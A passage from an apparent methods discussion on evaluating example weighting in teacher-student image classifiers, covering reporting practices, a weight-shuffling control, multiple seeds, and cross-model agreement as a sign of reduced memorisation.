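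A study should also report its weight decay, any batch normalisation, and results at several points in training, because a benefit after ten epochs may vanish after a thousand. Shuffling the weights among the examples, and keeping them fixed throughout training, would test whether the teacher's judgement matters. Judging small gains requires several random seeds, which can also reveal memorisation. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, found that networks trained on the same random labels made different predictions on new images, whereas networks that had learned to generalise tended to agree. If weighting makes separately trained students agree more on new data, it may be reducing their reliance on memorised examples, though the students could also be making the same mistakes.
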